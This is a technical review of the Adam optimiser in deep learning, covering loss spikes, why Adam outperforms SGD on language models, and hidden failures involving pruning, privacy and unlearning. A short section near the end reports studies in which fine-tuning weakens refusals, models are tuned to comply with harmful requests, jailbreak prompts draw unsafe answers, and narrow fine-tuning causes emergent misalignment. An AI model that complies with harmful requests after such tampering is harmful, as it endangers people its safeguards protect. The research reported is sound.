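*A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog et al., 2023) covers Meta's training runs for models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters, all with β1 = 0.9, β2 = 0.95 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The largest model had many loss spikes, most of which passed within about a dozen steps. The 65-billion-parameter model was moderately unstable, and the two smaller ones had no spikes.

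In the largest model, the early layers had gradients orders of magnitude smaller than the later ones, and in four layers the gradient's total size was well below ε. Adam barely moves such layers because ε in the denominator keeps the steps tiny. Since their weights hardly change and the batches are huge, their gradients become nearly the same from step to step, so m and √v become nearly equal in size. When an unusual batch then lifts these gradients above ε, Adam suddenly moves every weight in the layer by close to a full learning rate, which produces larger gradients and sets off a chain reaction. Consistent with this, the gradients in the early layers jumped one step before the loss did.

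On this account, a batch causes a spike only if it arrives while the optimiser is in a vulnerable state. This explains why Google's engineers had found that batches they skipped around a spike did no harm when they used them later.

The last part of the argument is weak. To show that such steps raise the loss, Molybog and colleagues treat the loss's curvature as a random matrix and conclude that the learning rate would have to be inversely proportional to the number of parameters. With 546 billion parameters, that would rule out almost any training by sign descent.

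Molybog and colleagues and Bai, Zhou and colleagues agree that spikes follow vanishing gradients, which Bai, Zhou and colleagues also saw in some layers of their 187-million-parameter model. But Bai, Zhou and colleagues recommend raising ε, while Molybog and colleagues suggest lowering it, perhaps to zero, so that the early layers never stall. If the slow decay of v causes the spikes, lowering ε raises the only ceiling on the effective step size, and setting it to zero removes that ceiling. With the largest model's learning rate of 0.00002, an ε of 10⁻⁸ already allows an effective step size of 2,000, enough to make any direction with a curvature above 0.019 unstable.

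### Slingshots and rounding errors

A different kind of spike appears when small networks keep training long after they have fitted every example. In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak and Littwin (2022) found that with adaptive optimisers and no weight decay, the last layer's weights grow quickly, the loss spikes, and the cycle repeats. In their experiments, grokking happened almost exclusively at the start of these slingshots. They saw the mechanism as a useful bias of adaptive optimisers.

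Most of the later evidence points to rounding. A classifier gives the correct class a probability of 1/(1 + r), where r is tiny when the network is confident. In the usual 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + r rounds to exactly 1 when r is below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which happens once the correct class's score leads by about 16.6. The gradient for that score is the probability minus 1, so it becomes exactly zero, while the gradients for the wrong classes stay slightly positive. Lucas Prieto and colleagues called this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). They found that higher precision, or a modified formula for the probabilities, let networks grok without weight decay.

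*Grokking or Glitching?* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) connected collapse to slingshots. The leftover gradients for the wrong classes push the last layer's weights and its inputs in opposite directions, and each makes the other grow. Eventually some example falls back below the cut-off and its missing gradient returns. By then v has shrunk almost to zero, so Adam takes a large step.

The strongest evidence comes from experiments that changed only the arithmetic. Computing the loss in 64 bits, with everything else still in 32, removed the spikes. Forcing the gradients of all the classes to add up to zero also removed them. A narrow network had spikes both early and late in training. In 64-bit arithmetic only the early ones remained, as one would expect if they came from the edge of stability.

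Adam's division contributes to these spikes only by making the multiplier so large. Just after the loss reached exactly zero, Liu and colleagues switched to plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 100,000, and the loss spiked at about the same time as it did with Adam. Unlike Adam, gradient descent did not recover.

Liu and colleagues calculated a step of 0.0004 at the spike, less than half the learning rate, and measured the same value. That step is not especially long, but it is unusual for so many weights to move that far at once. The calculation explains the step at the spike better than the smaller steps before it. If the earlier gradients had kept their signs, the same formula would give steps of about 0.0002, but the measured steps averaged 0.00001.

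*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) rewrites the loss so that the correct class's gradient never rounds to zero, which made the slingshots disappear. It also explains why ε matters. With weight decay, the correct score's lead stops growing at about ln(1/ε). This limit is 18.4 for the default ε of 10⁻⁸, slightly above the cut-off of 16.6, and 16.1 for 10⁻⁷, slightly below it. Without weight decay the lead keeps growing, which may be why Liu and colleagues needed an ε of 10⁻⁵ to remove every spike, while 10⁻⁶ only made them rarer.

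Barron and colleagues' results also make slingshots look less useful. On one arithmetic task without weight decay, a single spike cut accuracy on new examples from 61 to 23 per cent, while the network with the corrected loss reached 85 per cent. Slingshots can help when a network rescales the inputs to its last layer and has no weight decay, because each spike enlarges the weights, which is in effect an accidental cut in the learning rate.

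Ordinary training rarely produces slingshots. When Liu and colleagues trained one network on batches of 256 images, about half of the examples collapsed, but the other half kept v from decaying, and no spike followed. Their language model had no slingshot either, although about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero.

### Drift in a language model's output layer

Rounding can harm language models in another way. The last layer computes a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the gradients of the loss with respect to these scores add up to zero. SGD preserves this balance, but Adam divides the weight updates for common and rare words by different amounts, so the average score drifts. This drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

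Large runs usually compute these scores in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Between 128 and 256, this format can represent only whole numbers, and between 256 and 512, only even numbers. Once the scores have drifted that high, rounding removes the small differences that determine the probabilities. Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, trained models with 28 million parameters for about 28 times the usual number of tokens for their size. The loss diverged earliest when the last layer's calculations and stored weights were both in 16 bits, and later when only the calculations were. With 32 bits throughout the layer, it stayed stable in all five runs. They call these late, permanent failures time-bomb spikes.

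Switching only the last layer from AdamW to SGD with momentum also prevented the spikes. Barron and colleagues' corrected loss delayed the divergence but did not prevent it, so this problem is separate from slingshots. Chen and colleagues provoked the failure in small models with learning rates as high as 0.1, and they warn that spikes in larger models may behave differently. When Liu and colleagues computed only the loss more precisely in their language model, the average score drifted further, from 183 to 498.

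### What the usual remedies do

Clipping limits the gradient's size before Adam uses it. Chen and colleagues clipped gradients in all their runs and still got short spikes and permanent divergence. A fixed cap does not limit a gradient that is small in absolute terms but large relative to √v. *ZClip* uses a cap that adapts during training. *SPAM* (2025) found that small bumps in the loss coincided with sudden, extremely large gradients, and its remedy is to reset Adam's running averages.

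**Skipping batches** removes the data that triggers a spike. Chen and colleagues found that skipping the offending batches and restoring the optimiser's earlier state only postponed the next short spike. Ignoring the 0.2 per cent of tokens with the highest loss hid the spikes but slowed learning. Molybog and colleagues say that skipping works well only early in training. *Every FLOP Counts* reports better results from a combined method, which skips the update, mixes the skipped data into later batches, and lowers the learning rate if the spike persists.

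**A larger ε** limits the effective step size to α/ε. On a loss with curvature L and β1 = 0.9, an ε above α·L/38 prevents the instability. For α = 0.001 and L = 1, that threshold is 0.000026. Bai, Zhou and colleagues stopped a spike in a small network by raising ε to 0.1 as the spike began. An ε that large makes Adam behave much like SGD with momentum.

Lowering β2 made loss spikes rarer in Bai, Zhou and colleagues' runs, but it does not prevent every kind. Molybog and colleagues' 546-billion-parameter model and Chen and colleagues' small models all had spikes at β2 = 0.95.

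*Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) describes chemistry models whose loss jumped and never came back down. A much lower learning rate prevented the jumps but slowed training and left a higher final loss. Models with fewer than ten layers had no jumps, and smaller batches made the jumps happen earlier.

### Telling the causes apart

Several of these accounts can be true at once, since a single run may have more than one kind of spike. They predict different responses to the same change:

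| Change | Slow decay of v | Stalled early layers | Softmax collapse | Drift in the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger ε | Fewer spikes (measured) | More spikes | Fewer spikes (measured) | No clear prediction |
| Lower β2 | Fewer spikes (measured) | More spikes | Spikes remain (measured) | No clear prediction |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer and the loss | No change | No change | No spikes (measured) | No spikes (measured) |
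| Smaller batches | No clear prediction | Fewer spikes | Fewer spikes (measured) | Earlier divergence (measured) |

Molybog and colleagues advise averaging over more steps, which implies that a lower β2 would cause more spikes. They write that lowering β1 and β2 would lengthen the averaging, but it would shorten it.

The chemistry models' loss jumped earlier with smaller batches, which is evidence against stalled layers as the cause there, though the jumps' dependence on depth fits that explanation. For large language models, ε is the most informative setting to vary. One could start from a copy saved well before a spike, so that stalled layers have time to start moving again, and replay the same batches with ε at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹². The spike should shrink at 10⁻⁶ and grow at 10⁻¹² if slow decay of v is the cause, and do the reverse if stalled layers are. Molybog and colleagues did not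 report trying a lower ε on their largest model, and Bai, Zhou and colleagues raised it only in a small network.

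## Language models, where Adam succeeds and gradient descent struggles

Despite loss spikes, most teams train language models with Adam or AdamW, because SGD trains transformers much more slowly. In *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?* (2019), Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues tuned SGD extensively on BERT, an early transformer language model, but it still lagged far behind Adam. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, SGD with momentum beat Adam. In the 2026 lecture *Adam, Gradient Descent and Zipf's law*, Kunstner describes Adam's improvement as small on many tasks but about tenfold on language models. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this gap, and each suggests where Adam should not help.

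### Heavy-tailed noise

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues began by measuring gradient noise, the difference between the gradient on one batch and the gradient on all the data. They kept each network at its starting weights and measured the noise on every batch. On the ResNet-50, the noise sizes clustered around their average. On BERT, the distribution was heavy-tailed, meaning a few batches had noise many times larger than average. Their estimate of BERT's noise variance had still not settled after nearly ten million samples.

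Heavy-tailed noise harms SGD because each step is proportional to the gradient, so one unusual batch can move the parameters far off course. If the variance is infinite, even on the loss x²/2 the expected squared gradient is infinite after a single step, whatever the fixed learning rate. Clipping the gradient prevents this, and Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that clipped SGD converges at the best possible rate under such noise. Adam has a similar safeguard because a large gradient also increases the denominator of the update, but on skewed data this makes Adam settle in the wrong place.

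Clipping sped up SGD on BERT, but SGD still did worse than Adam. A method that clipped each coordinate separately, with a threshold based on recent gradient sizes, did better than Adam. So protecting against rare, extreme batches was not enough, and treating each coordinate separately seemed to matter too.

If noise were the main cause, Adam's advantage would be small where the noise is well behaved, as on ImageNet. It would also shrink as batches grow, because averaging over more examples reduces the noise.

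### Training without noise

Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap*, tested the effect of batch size by increasing it in stages up to the whole data set. They used two image tasks and three language tasks. The language tasks were training a small transformer on the Penn Treebank, training a larger one on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuning a pretrained model to answer questions. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser and batch size, and compared training losses.

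On the language tasks, the gap between Adam and SGD grew with the batch size and was widest with the full data set, where there is no sampling noise. SGD's loss followed nearly the same path at every batch size, so SGD gained little from less noisy gradients. Adam reached the same loss or a lower one in fewer steps.

They then tried two simpler methods. Normalised gradient descent rescales the whole gradient to a fixed length without changing its direction. It improved on SGD, but its gains levelled off as batches grew. Sign descent also changes the direction. It could be worse than SGD with small batches, but with the full data set and momentum it closed most of the gap to Adam and sometimes beat it. Most of Adam's advantage in these runs therefore came from evening out the steps across parameters, and its running averages mainly helped with small batches.

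The full-batch runs took few steps at a constant learning rate, so they may describe only the beginning of training. They rule out noise as the main cause of Adam's advantage in that setting, but noise may contribute in ordinary small-batch runs. Theorists still study the small-batch case, and *Can Adaptive Gradient Methods Converge under Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2026) calls the reason for adaptive methods' strong performance under heavy-tailed noise "largely unclear".

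### Common and rare words

A language model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so each word is a class. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. In a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the most common word would make up about 10 per cent of the text, but words outside the top hundred would still make up nearly half.

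Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues argue in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) that this imbalance is a major reason SGD is slow. A simplified version of their argument uses two words, a common one that makes up 10 per cent of the text and a rare one that makes up 0.01 per cent. Each word has one weight, which starts at a distance of 1 from its best value. The loss is the sum of half of each squared distance, weighted by the word's frequency, so each weight's gradient is its distance times its word's frequency.

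With a learning rate of 10, gradient descent fits the common word in one step, but each step moves the rare word's weight only a thousandth of the remaining distance to its target. Sign descent with a learning rate of 0.01 moves both weights at the same speed.

| Steps | Common word's distance, gradient descent | Rare word's distance, gradient descent | Either word's distance, sign descent |
|---|---|---|---|
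| 1 | 0 | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.905 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.368 | 0 |

A higher learning rate does not help gradient descent, because above 20 the common word's weight overshoots by more at every step. Sign descent's exact zero depends on the numbers chosen. From most starting points it would oscillate within 0.01 of the best value.

One rare word hardly affects the average loss, but thousands together do. Suppose the other 90 per cent of the text consists of 9,000 words as rare as this one. After 100 steps, gradient descent still has 74 per cent of its starting loss, while sign descent has almost none. By contrast, when a problem has two classes in a ratio of 99 to 1, slow progress on the rare class affects only 1 per cent of the examples.

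Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues saw this pattern in GPT-2 small. They sorted the words by frequency into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the text. SGD made little or no progress on the groups with the rarest words, while Adam made progress on all of them.

To find out whether imbalance was the cause, they added it to image tasks on which gradient descent normally does well:

- They gave MNIST about 10,000 extra classes with five images each, by copying digits and adding a barcode in one corner, so that rare classes made up half the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves.
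- They chose ImageNet photographs so that class frequencies followed Zipf's law. Adam then beat SGD on a ResNet-18, although the two had performed similarly on an evenly balanced subset of similar size. A vision transformer gave the same result.

Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also improved SGD. These experiments are stronger evidence than the comparison of noise distributions because they directly changed the suspected cause. The experiments measured training loss, although the GPT-2 pattern also appeared on held-out text.

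Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues also proved the effect for a linear classifier in which each class has its own input feature, assuming infinitely small steps. Under gradient descent, a class's loss falls like 1/(frequency × time), so a class half as common takes twice as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that does not depend on the class's frequency.

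Class imbalance is neither sufficient nor necessary for gradient descent to struggle. If the inputs for different examples are nearly at right angles, gradient descent fits rare classes as fast as common ones. Milligan's master's thesis, *What Does the Adam Optimizer Actually Adapt To?* (2025), studied networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. The classes were balanced, yet gradient descent made almost no progress with the usual data preparation. The input features recorded which words appeared in each document, so some features were much more frequent than others. Rescaling each feature to zero mean and unit variance removed most of the gap with Adam. Milligan also points to *Linear attention is (maybe) all you need (to understand transformer optimization)* (2023), in which a simplified transformer shows many of the same training difficulties as full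 transformers on a regression task that has no word classes.

If this explanation is right, Adam should have little advantage when classes and features are about equally common. The results on CIFAR-10 and standard ImageNet fit this prediction. ImageNet-21K fits it less well, because its classes are very unequal in size and SGD could still beat Adam on it.

### How the number of steps grows with the vocabulary

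*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) calculates how long both methods take on a very simple language model. The model predicts the next word from the current word alone and has one weight for each pair of words. Kunstner and Bach use a squared loss and exact gradients, and assume that word frequencies and next-word frequencies are both proportional to 1/kᵃ, where k is the frequency rank. Zipf's law is the case a = 1.

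Let d be the number of words in the vocabulary and r the share of the initial excess loss that remains at the end of training. Under Zipf's law, gradient descent needs a number of steps that grows like d^(1−r), which is almost proportional to d when r is small. Sign descent needs a number of steps proportional to √d, if its learning rate suits the planned length of the run. With 32,000 tokens from real web text, both methods closely followed these predictions.

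The lecture estimates that sign descent is 100 times faster than gradient descent for a vocabulary of d = 10,000 words, which is the ratio of d to √d. The speed-up is smaller when the constants in Kunstner and Bach's equations are kept. To cut the loss to a tenth, gradient descent needs about 1,400 steps and sign descent about 110, a ratio of 12. To cut it to a hundredth, they need about 7,600 and 390, a ratio of 20.

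The ranking reverses when word frequencies fall faster than Zipf's law predicts. With a = 2, gradient descent needs only about 15 steps to cut the loss to a tenth, however large the vocabulary. Sign descent needs about 140 steps for 10,000 words, and more for a larger vocabulary. A few common words then account for nearly all the loss, so gradient descent can cut it quickly without fitting the rest. Sign descent is slower because the weights for rare words all hop around their best values, and these small errors add up. Keeping them small requires a low learning rate, which slows progress on the common words.

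This predicts precisely where an Adam-like method should lose, but the failures in earlier sections do not test the prediction, because CIFAR-10's classes are equally common and the problems with skewed data concern where Adam settles, not how quickly.

### Differences in curvature

Imbalance slows gradient descent because it causes the loss to curve much more sharply along some parameters than others. In the two-word example, the curvatures are 0.1 and 0.0001. The sharpest direction limits the learning rate to a value far too small for the flat directions.

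Adam divides by the size of the gradient, not by the curvature, so it helps only if the two are related. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues showed how such a relation arises in a model's last layer. At the start of training, the curvature is the same for every class. Once the model has learned to give the right class a probability p, the gradient for a common class's weights is roughly proportional to the class's frequency times (1 − p), and the curvature is roughly proportional to the frequency times p(1 − p). Because both include the frequency as a factor, dividing by the gradient's size approximately corrects for differences in curvature between classes.

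Another explanation, a 2024 proposal recounted by Milligan, is that the Hessian of a transformer consists of blocks, with similar curvature inside each block and very different curvature between them. On this view, Adam works because it gives each block a suitable step size. Two experiments support it. In one, a variant called Adam-mini shared a single second moment across each block and performed as well as Adam. In the other, researchers matched Adam while training most of the network with SGD, using Adam only for the last layer and the parameters of the normalisation layers. Both methods still needed special treatment for the last layer, where word imbalance acts directly, so the results also fit the word-imbalance explanation.

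But the blocks are not independent. Milligan and collaborators measured how much each part of the Hessian contributes to the change in a gradient entry when the weights move. Individual entries inside a neuron's block were much larger, but there were far more entries linking it to other layers. When the weights moved in a random direction, those links contributed about five times as much as the neuron's own block, so a theory that ignores them leaves out most of the change in the gradient.

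If Adam benefits from curvature differences that line up with neurons and layers, mixing the weights with a random rotation should remove the benefit. Consistent with this, a random rotation slowed Adam in experiments on GPT-2 but barely affected it on a ResNet-50.

A related explanation concerns the training path. Gradient descent is slow when the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, is high. According to Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues found that Adam follows a path on which a robust version of this number is lower. Others found that Adam's update points in a better direction than the gradient does. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues object that such measurements describe what happens when Adam succeeds but do not identify the property of the problem that makes it succeed. The measurements are also of little use for predicting failure, since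 one has to run Adam to find its path. Good conditioning does not prevent spikes either, as Adam spikes even on the one-parameter loss θ²/2.

### How far specialists agree

In *Is numerical optimization theory irrelevant to machine learning practice in 2026?*, Mark Schmidt, who worked on both the noise and the imbalance experiments, gives the field's current view. He concludes that Adam helps while the gradient is large compared with its noise, which is typical of early training and large batches. He attributes Adam's advantage to the imbalance in word frequencies and, following an older explanation, to the large steps it takes on rare but informative features. He still describes Adam's properties as poorly understood. For example, momentum seems to help sign descent on rotated problems, and he says he has no idea why.

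Milligan argues that imbalance contributes significantly, but does not claim it is the only cause, and treats what adaptive optimisers adapt to as an open question. Kunstner makes a stronger claim in his lecture, that imbalance in data frequencies is the bottleneck. Milligan, Kunstner and Schmidt have published together, and Schmidt supervised Milligan's thesis, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

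Schmidt states on one slide that Adam does not help with small batches, citing the 2023 experiments, but in those experiments Adam beat SGD by a large margin on language tasks even with small batches. Milligan describes two 2025 studies in which still smaller batches improved both optimisers and brought SGD close to Adam. This is further evidence against the noise explanation, under which smaller, noisier batches should have hurt SGD most.

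Milligan conjectures that a small batch hides the imbalance. If nearly every example in the batch belongs to a different class, no class dominates that step. This might also explain why SGD did well on ImageNet-21K with small batches, but nobody has tested the conjecture.

### What Muon's gains suggest

Muon became popular through contests to train a small language model as fast as possible. It is essentially sign descent on the singular values of the gradient matrix, so its gains over Adam suggest that Adam corrects only some of the imbalance in a language model.

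In the first and last layers, the imbalance between common and rare words falls along individual weights, so Adam can correct it. In the layers between, a pattern in the text may affect a combination of many weights. Kunstner hypothesises that gradients inside the network form clusters of very different sizes, with similar directions within a cluster and nearly unrelated directions across clusters. If so, common patterns would produce a few large singular values and rare patterns many small ones, and Muon would learn both at a similar pace, whatever their directions.

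Some evidence from rotated coordinates fits this idea. Milligan and collaborators found that running Adam along the singular directions of GPT-2's gradients speeds up training and makes the singular values of Adam's updates more equal, as Muon's are. Randomly rotating all the weights slows training and makes the singular values less equal. This correlation does not show that clusters of rare patterns are the reason.

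Muon's gains also look much smaller than Adam's gain over SGD. Schmidt cites a 2025 comparison in which newer optimisers sped up training less than their inventors claimed, and even less on larger models. He also cites a team that tried newer methods on language models and went back to AdamW. If Kunstner's hypothesis is right, imbalance inside the network is probably a smaller obstacle than imbalance between words.

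Learning weak patterns faster should hurt when those patterns are mostly noise. Singh's matrix experiments fit this, since Muon stopped outperforming gradient descent once too much of the hidden matrix lay outside the main patterns.

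## Relying on an optimiser in a setting where it has not been tested

Adam trains language models faster than SGD, but researchers still disagree about why, and the reason affects how well it should work on a new kind of problem. Suppose a team plans to train a transformer with large batches on sensor readings in which every class and feature is about equally common. If Adam does well on language because some words are far rarer than others, it should have little advantage here. If it does well because the blocks of a transformer differ in curvature, it should keep its advantage. If it does well because it tolerates heavy-tailed noise, the large batches should remove most of the benefit.

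Without an agreed explanation, the team can only treat past problems as a sample. An optimiser that fails on one problem in ten would still succeed on thirty in a row about 4 per cent of the time. That calculation also assumes that the new problem comes from the same pool as the old ones. The pool is biased, because researchers mostly publish networks that trained well. They have often designed those networks using Adam or a close relative, so a design that Adam cannot train may be abandoned before anyone counts it as a failure.

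### The case for trust

People have used Adam on text, images, molecules and games for more than a decade, so a new problem usually resembles one it has already handled. Most of the failures theorists have proved are small or slow at ordinary settings. When a run goes badly, tuning usually fixes it, as it did on CIFAR-10. Yushun Zhang recommends tuning β2 first.

Benchmarks give a fairer comparison because they fix the tuning budget in advance. AdamW has been hard to beat in one of them, AlgoPerf. However, an optimiser that does well on one task can do poorly on a similar one. On AlgoPerf's two ImageNet tasks, nearly all the entries that succeeded on the vision transformer failed on the ResNet-50.

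Tuning is also expensive for the largest models. Zhang notes that training can cost millions of dollars, which makes even a small risk from an unknown cause hard to accept. A team that can afford only one full run has to tune on smaller models, where loss spikes like those in the training of Meta's largest model may not appear.

### Pruned weights that moved off zero

Tuning can fix only the failures that people notice. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (Di Cecco, 2026) describes a failure that did not show in the model's accuracy.

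The goal was an additive model, whose prediction is a sum of separate functions, one for each input feature. Such models are useful in medicine, for example, because a doctor can plot each function and check it. An ordinary network mixes its features, so Di Cecco trained one with a penalty on mixing. The penalty takes two data points, x and y, swaps one feature between them to get x′ and y′, and computes

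Q = f(x) − f(x′) − f(y′) + f(y).

If f is additive, the terms cancel and Q is zero. If f multiplies two features and the points are (1, 1) and (3, 2), swapping the first feature gives Q = 1 − 3 − 2 + 6 = 2.

The penalty made the mixing very small but did not remove it. Di Cecco therefore assigned each first-layer unit to one feature, set its weights from the other features to zero, and grouped the second-layer units in a similar way. Training then continued with a mask marking the weights that had to stay at zero. The network was trained to predict Californian house values from eight features, and the mask covered 448 of its 512 first-layer weights.

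Adam moved the masked weights even though their gradients were zero, because m, its running average of gradients, still contained gradients from before the pruning. If a weight's gradient was steady until the pruning and zero afterwards, Adam's next step is about 0.90 learning rates, the one after is 0.81, and the steps add up to about 9. At Di Cecco's learning rate of 0.001, the weight ends up about 0.009 from zero and stays there. SGD with momentum also moves masked weights, but in proportion to their old gradients, whereas Adam moves a weight with a tiny gradient just as far as any other. Plain SGD would leave the weight at zero.

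The gap between the network and a truly additive one rose about 30,000-fold, from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻², while accuracy still looked fine. Mixing helps on this task, since an unrestricted network has a squared error of 0.28, compared with 0.38 for the best additive network. A little unwanted mixing would tend to lower the error, so nobody could tell from the training loss or the test error that the plots no longer described the whole model.

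Di Cecco concludes that a guarantee was relied on in a setting where its conditions did not hold. A mask keeps weights at zero only if the entire update rule respects it, and Adam's running averages, which are part of that rule, had built up before the mask was applied. Di Cecco fixed the problem by setting the masked weights back to zero after every step. Clearing m when pruning should also work if the later gradients are zero. This is one author's report on a small model, but the arithmetic does not depend on the model's size, and Di Cecco expects the same fault in other software that combines masks with adaptive optimisers.

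Tuning can also damage a property that nobody is measuring. When Di Cecco let an automatic search choose the penalty strength by accuracy alone, it picked about 0.06 instead of the default of 1. This cut the error from 0.328 to 0.301, mostly by giving up additivity.

### Properties that the loss does not measure

Two runs with similar loss curves can converge to different solutions. Gronich and Vardi's results imply that changing Adam's learning-rate schedule can affect which margin training favours while hardly changing how fast the loss falls late in training.

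The solution an optimiser reaches can affect how much of the training data someone can recover from the weights. In the linear problem with one training example, gradient descent's weights are proportional to the example's features, so anyone who has the weights can recover the example up to its scale. Adam's weights all have the same magnitude, so they reveal only the signs of the features.

Similarly, after gradient descent has trained a network classifier far beyond a perfect fit, its weights are close to a weighted sum of the gradients from the training examples nearest the boundary. An attacker who has the weights can try to reconstruct those examples by searching for inputs whose gradients combine to give the weights, as Haim and colleagues did in 2022. In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) adapted the attack to Adam and Muon. They tried to recover 500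 training images from networks with two hidden layers. They scored the 30 best reconstructions on how closely they matched real training images, and counted a score above 0.4 as recognisable.

| Training images | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, odd or even | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| CIFAR-10, vehicles or animals | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, ten classes | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

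All three optimisers reached a similar, near-zero training loss, although SGD needed a million steps and the others only 10,000. Adam still scored lowest when the researchers changed the number of images or the shape of the network. Muon's lead over SGD was less stable. With 100 images and all the networks trained to a lower loss, Muon scored 0.70, SGD 0.62 and Adam 0.15.

Habani and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimiser can be a practical privacy control, though they offer no formal guarantee. Relying on Adam for privacy would be unwise, because their attack on it assumes that Adam maximises the max-norm margin. Gronich and Vardi's results make that doubtful for a three-layer network whose learning rate is constant or falls slowly, since each weight's step size then becomes fixed late in training. If the assumption is wrong, the attack could fail even though the weights still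 held the images. An attacker who also had the saved values of v would know those step sizes and might do better, but Habani and colleagues did not test this. In their Muon networks, Muon trained only the matrix between the hidden layers, and SGD trained the rest.

Differences between optimisers can also stay hidden until someone changes the finished model. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made two language models, each with 7 billion parameters, forget particular texts. One had to forget BBC news articles and the other Harry Potter books. They compared Adam, versions of Adam that compress the gradient to 8 bits or 1 bit, and Sophia, which also uses estimates of curvature. All four made the models forget to a similar degree. They then compressed the weights to 4 bits, a common way to save memory, and more of the forgotten content came back with Adam and Sophia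 than with 1-bit Adam. They attribute this to cruder optimisers ending in regions where small changes to the weights matter less.

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should choose optimisers partly for the kind of solution they produce. In one example, they trained a small network on the digits 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3, and so on. With Adam, the network ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help. With Shampoo, it still recognised some of the earlier digits. They attribute the difference to Shampoo correcting for how a change in one weight affects the gradients of others, which avoids needless changes to the weights and keeps the network's representations of different digits more distinct.

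Pascanu and colleagues describe these small examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method, so they are weak evidence about large models. They also accept that redesigning the network could often achieve the same effect. However, they argue that a team fine-tuning an existing large model cannot redesign it but can still change the optimiser.

### Fine-tuning and safety behaviour

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of data, can weaken these refusals even if the new data are harmless. There is little evidence that the choice of optimiser matters much here. *TamperBench* (2026) reports the most direct comparison, in which models were fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. Adding SGD and Adafactor to the search for attacks gave none stronger than those found with AdamW alone. This does not show whether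 the optimisers differ in how much they weaken safety by accident.

The other training settings do matter. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, used AdamW to train the chat model Llama-2-7B on a harmless set of instructions. With ordinary settings, the model gave unsafe responses to 16 per cent of harmful requests. Changing the learning rate, the batch size and the number of batches per step cut this to under 5 per cent and raised the model's usefulness score from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 10. On prompts designed to get around refusals, the rate of unsafe responses fell only from 58 to 49 per cent.

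Kim and colleagues also added random noise to the original model's weights. Noise strong enough to remove the safety behaviour reduced usefulness much less, so a team that measures only usefulness could miss the damage.

In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found this consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. It appeared after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often avoid it.

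Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no meaningful difference in that behaviour at similar or lower training loss. They did not compare Adam with another optimiser.

### The alchemy dispute of 2017

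The argument over relying on methods that nobody can fully explain intensified in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, said that machine learning had become alchemy. He was accepting a Test of Time award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a 2007 paper with Ben Recht. He said alchemists had made real advances in metallurgy, glass and medicine but had also held false theories. He thought relying on such methods was acceptable for photo-sharing services but not for systems that affect health care or public debate.

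In one of Rahimi's examples, gradient descent trained a network with only two linear layers on a badly conditioned target. It made quick progress and then almost stopped, although an older method solved the problem almost exactly. Someone who saw a larger network stall in this way would not know why. Rahimi asked for more simple experiments and simple theorems.

Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, publicly called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering often comes before theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought the demand for guarantees had done harm before, by leading researchers to abandon neural networks for more than a decade despite good results.

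LeCun's argument fits Adam's success on language models, where people could see the loss fall long before anyone had a sound convergence proof. It is much weaker for failures that don't show up in the loss or the accuracy, like the one with the pruned weights. Simple experiments of the kind Rahimi wanted, such as the three-slope problem and the digits with barcodes, have also taught researchers a lot about Adam.

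### Practical checks

A team that wants to use Adam on a new problem can run several checks beforehand or during training.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy problems with known answers | Coding errors, drift on skewed gradients, masked weights that move | Anything specific to the real network | Minutes |
| A second optimiser | Results that another method would improve | Faults that both methods share | At least one more tuned run |
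| Rotated or twin runs | Dependence on arbitrary coordinates | Faults that appear in both runs | One more run, or a few steps for twins |
| Logging step sizes | Coming spikes, stalled layers, overshoot | Slow drift to a wrong answer | A few numbers per layer |
| Sweeps of β2 and ε | Unsuitable memory length, harm from Adam's division | Failures that appear only at full size | About 8 to 20 runs |

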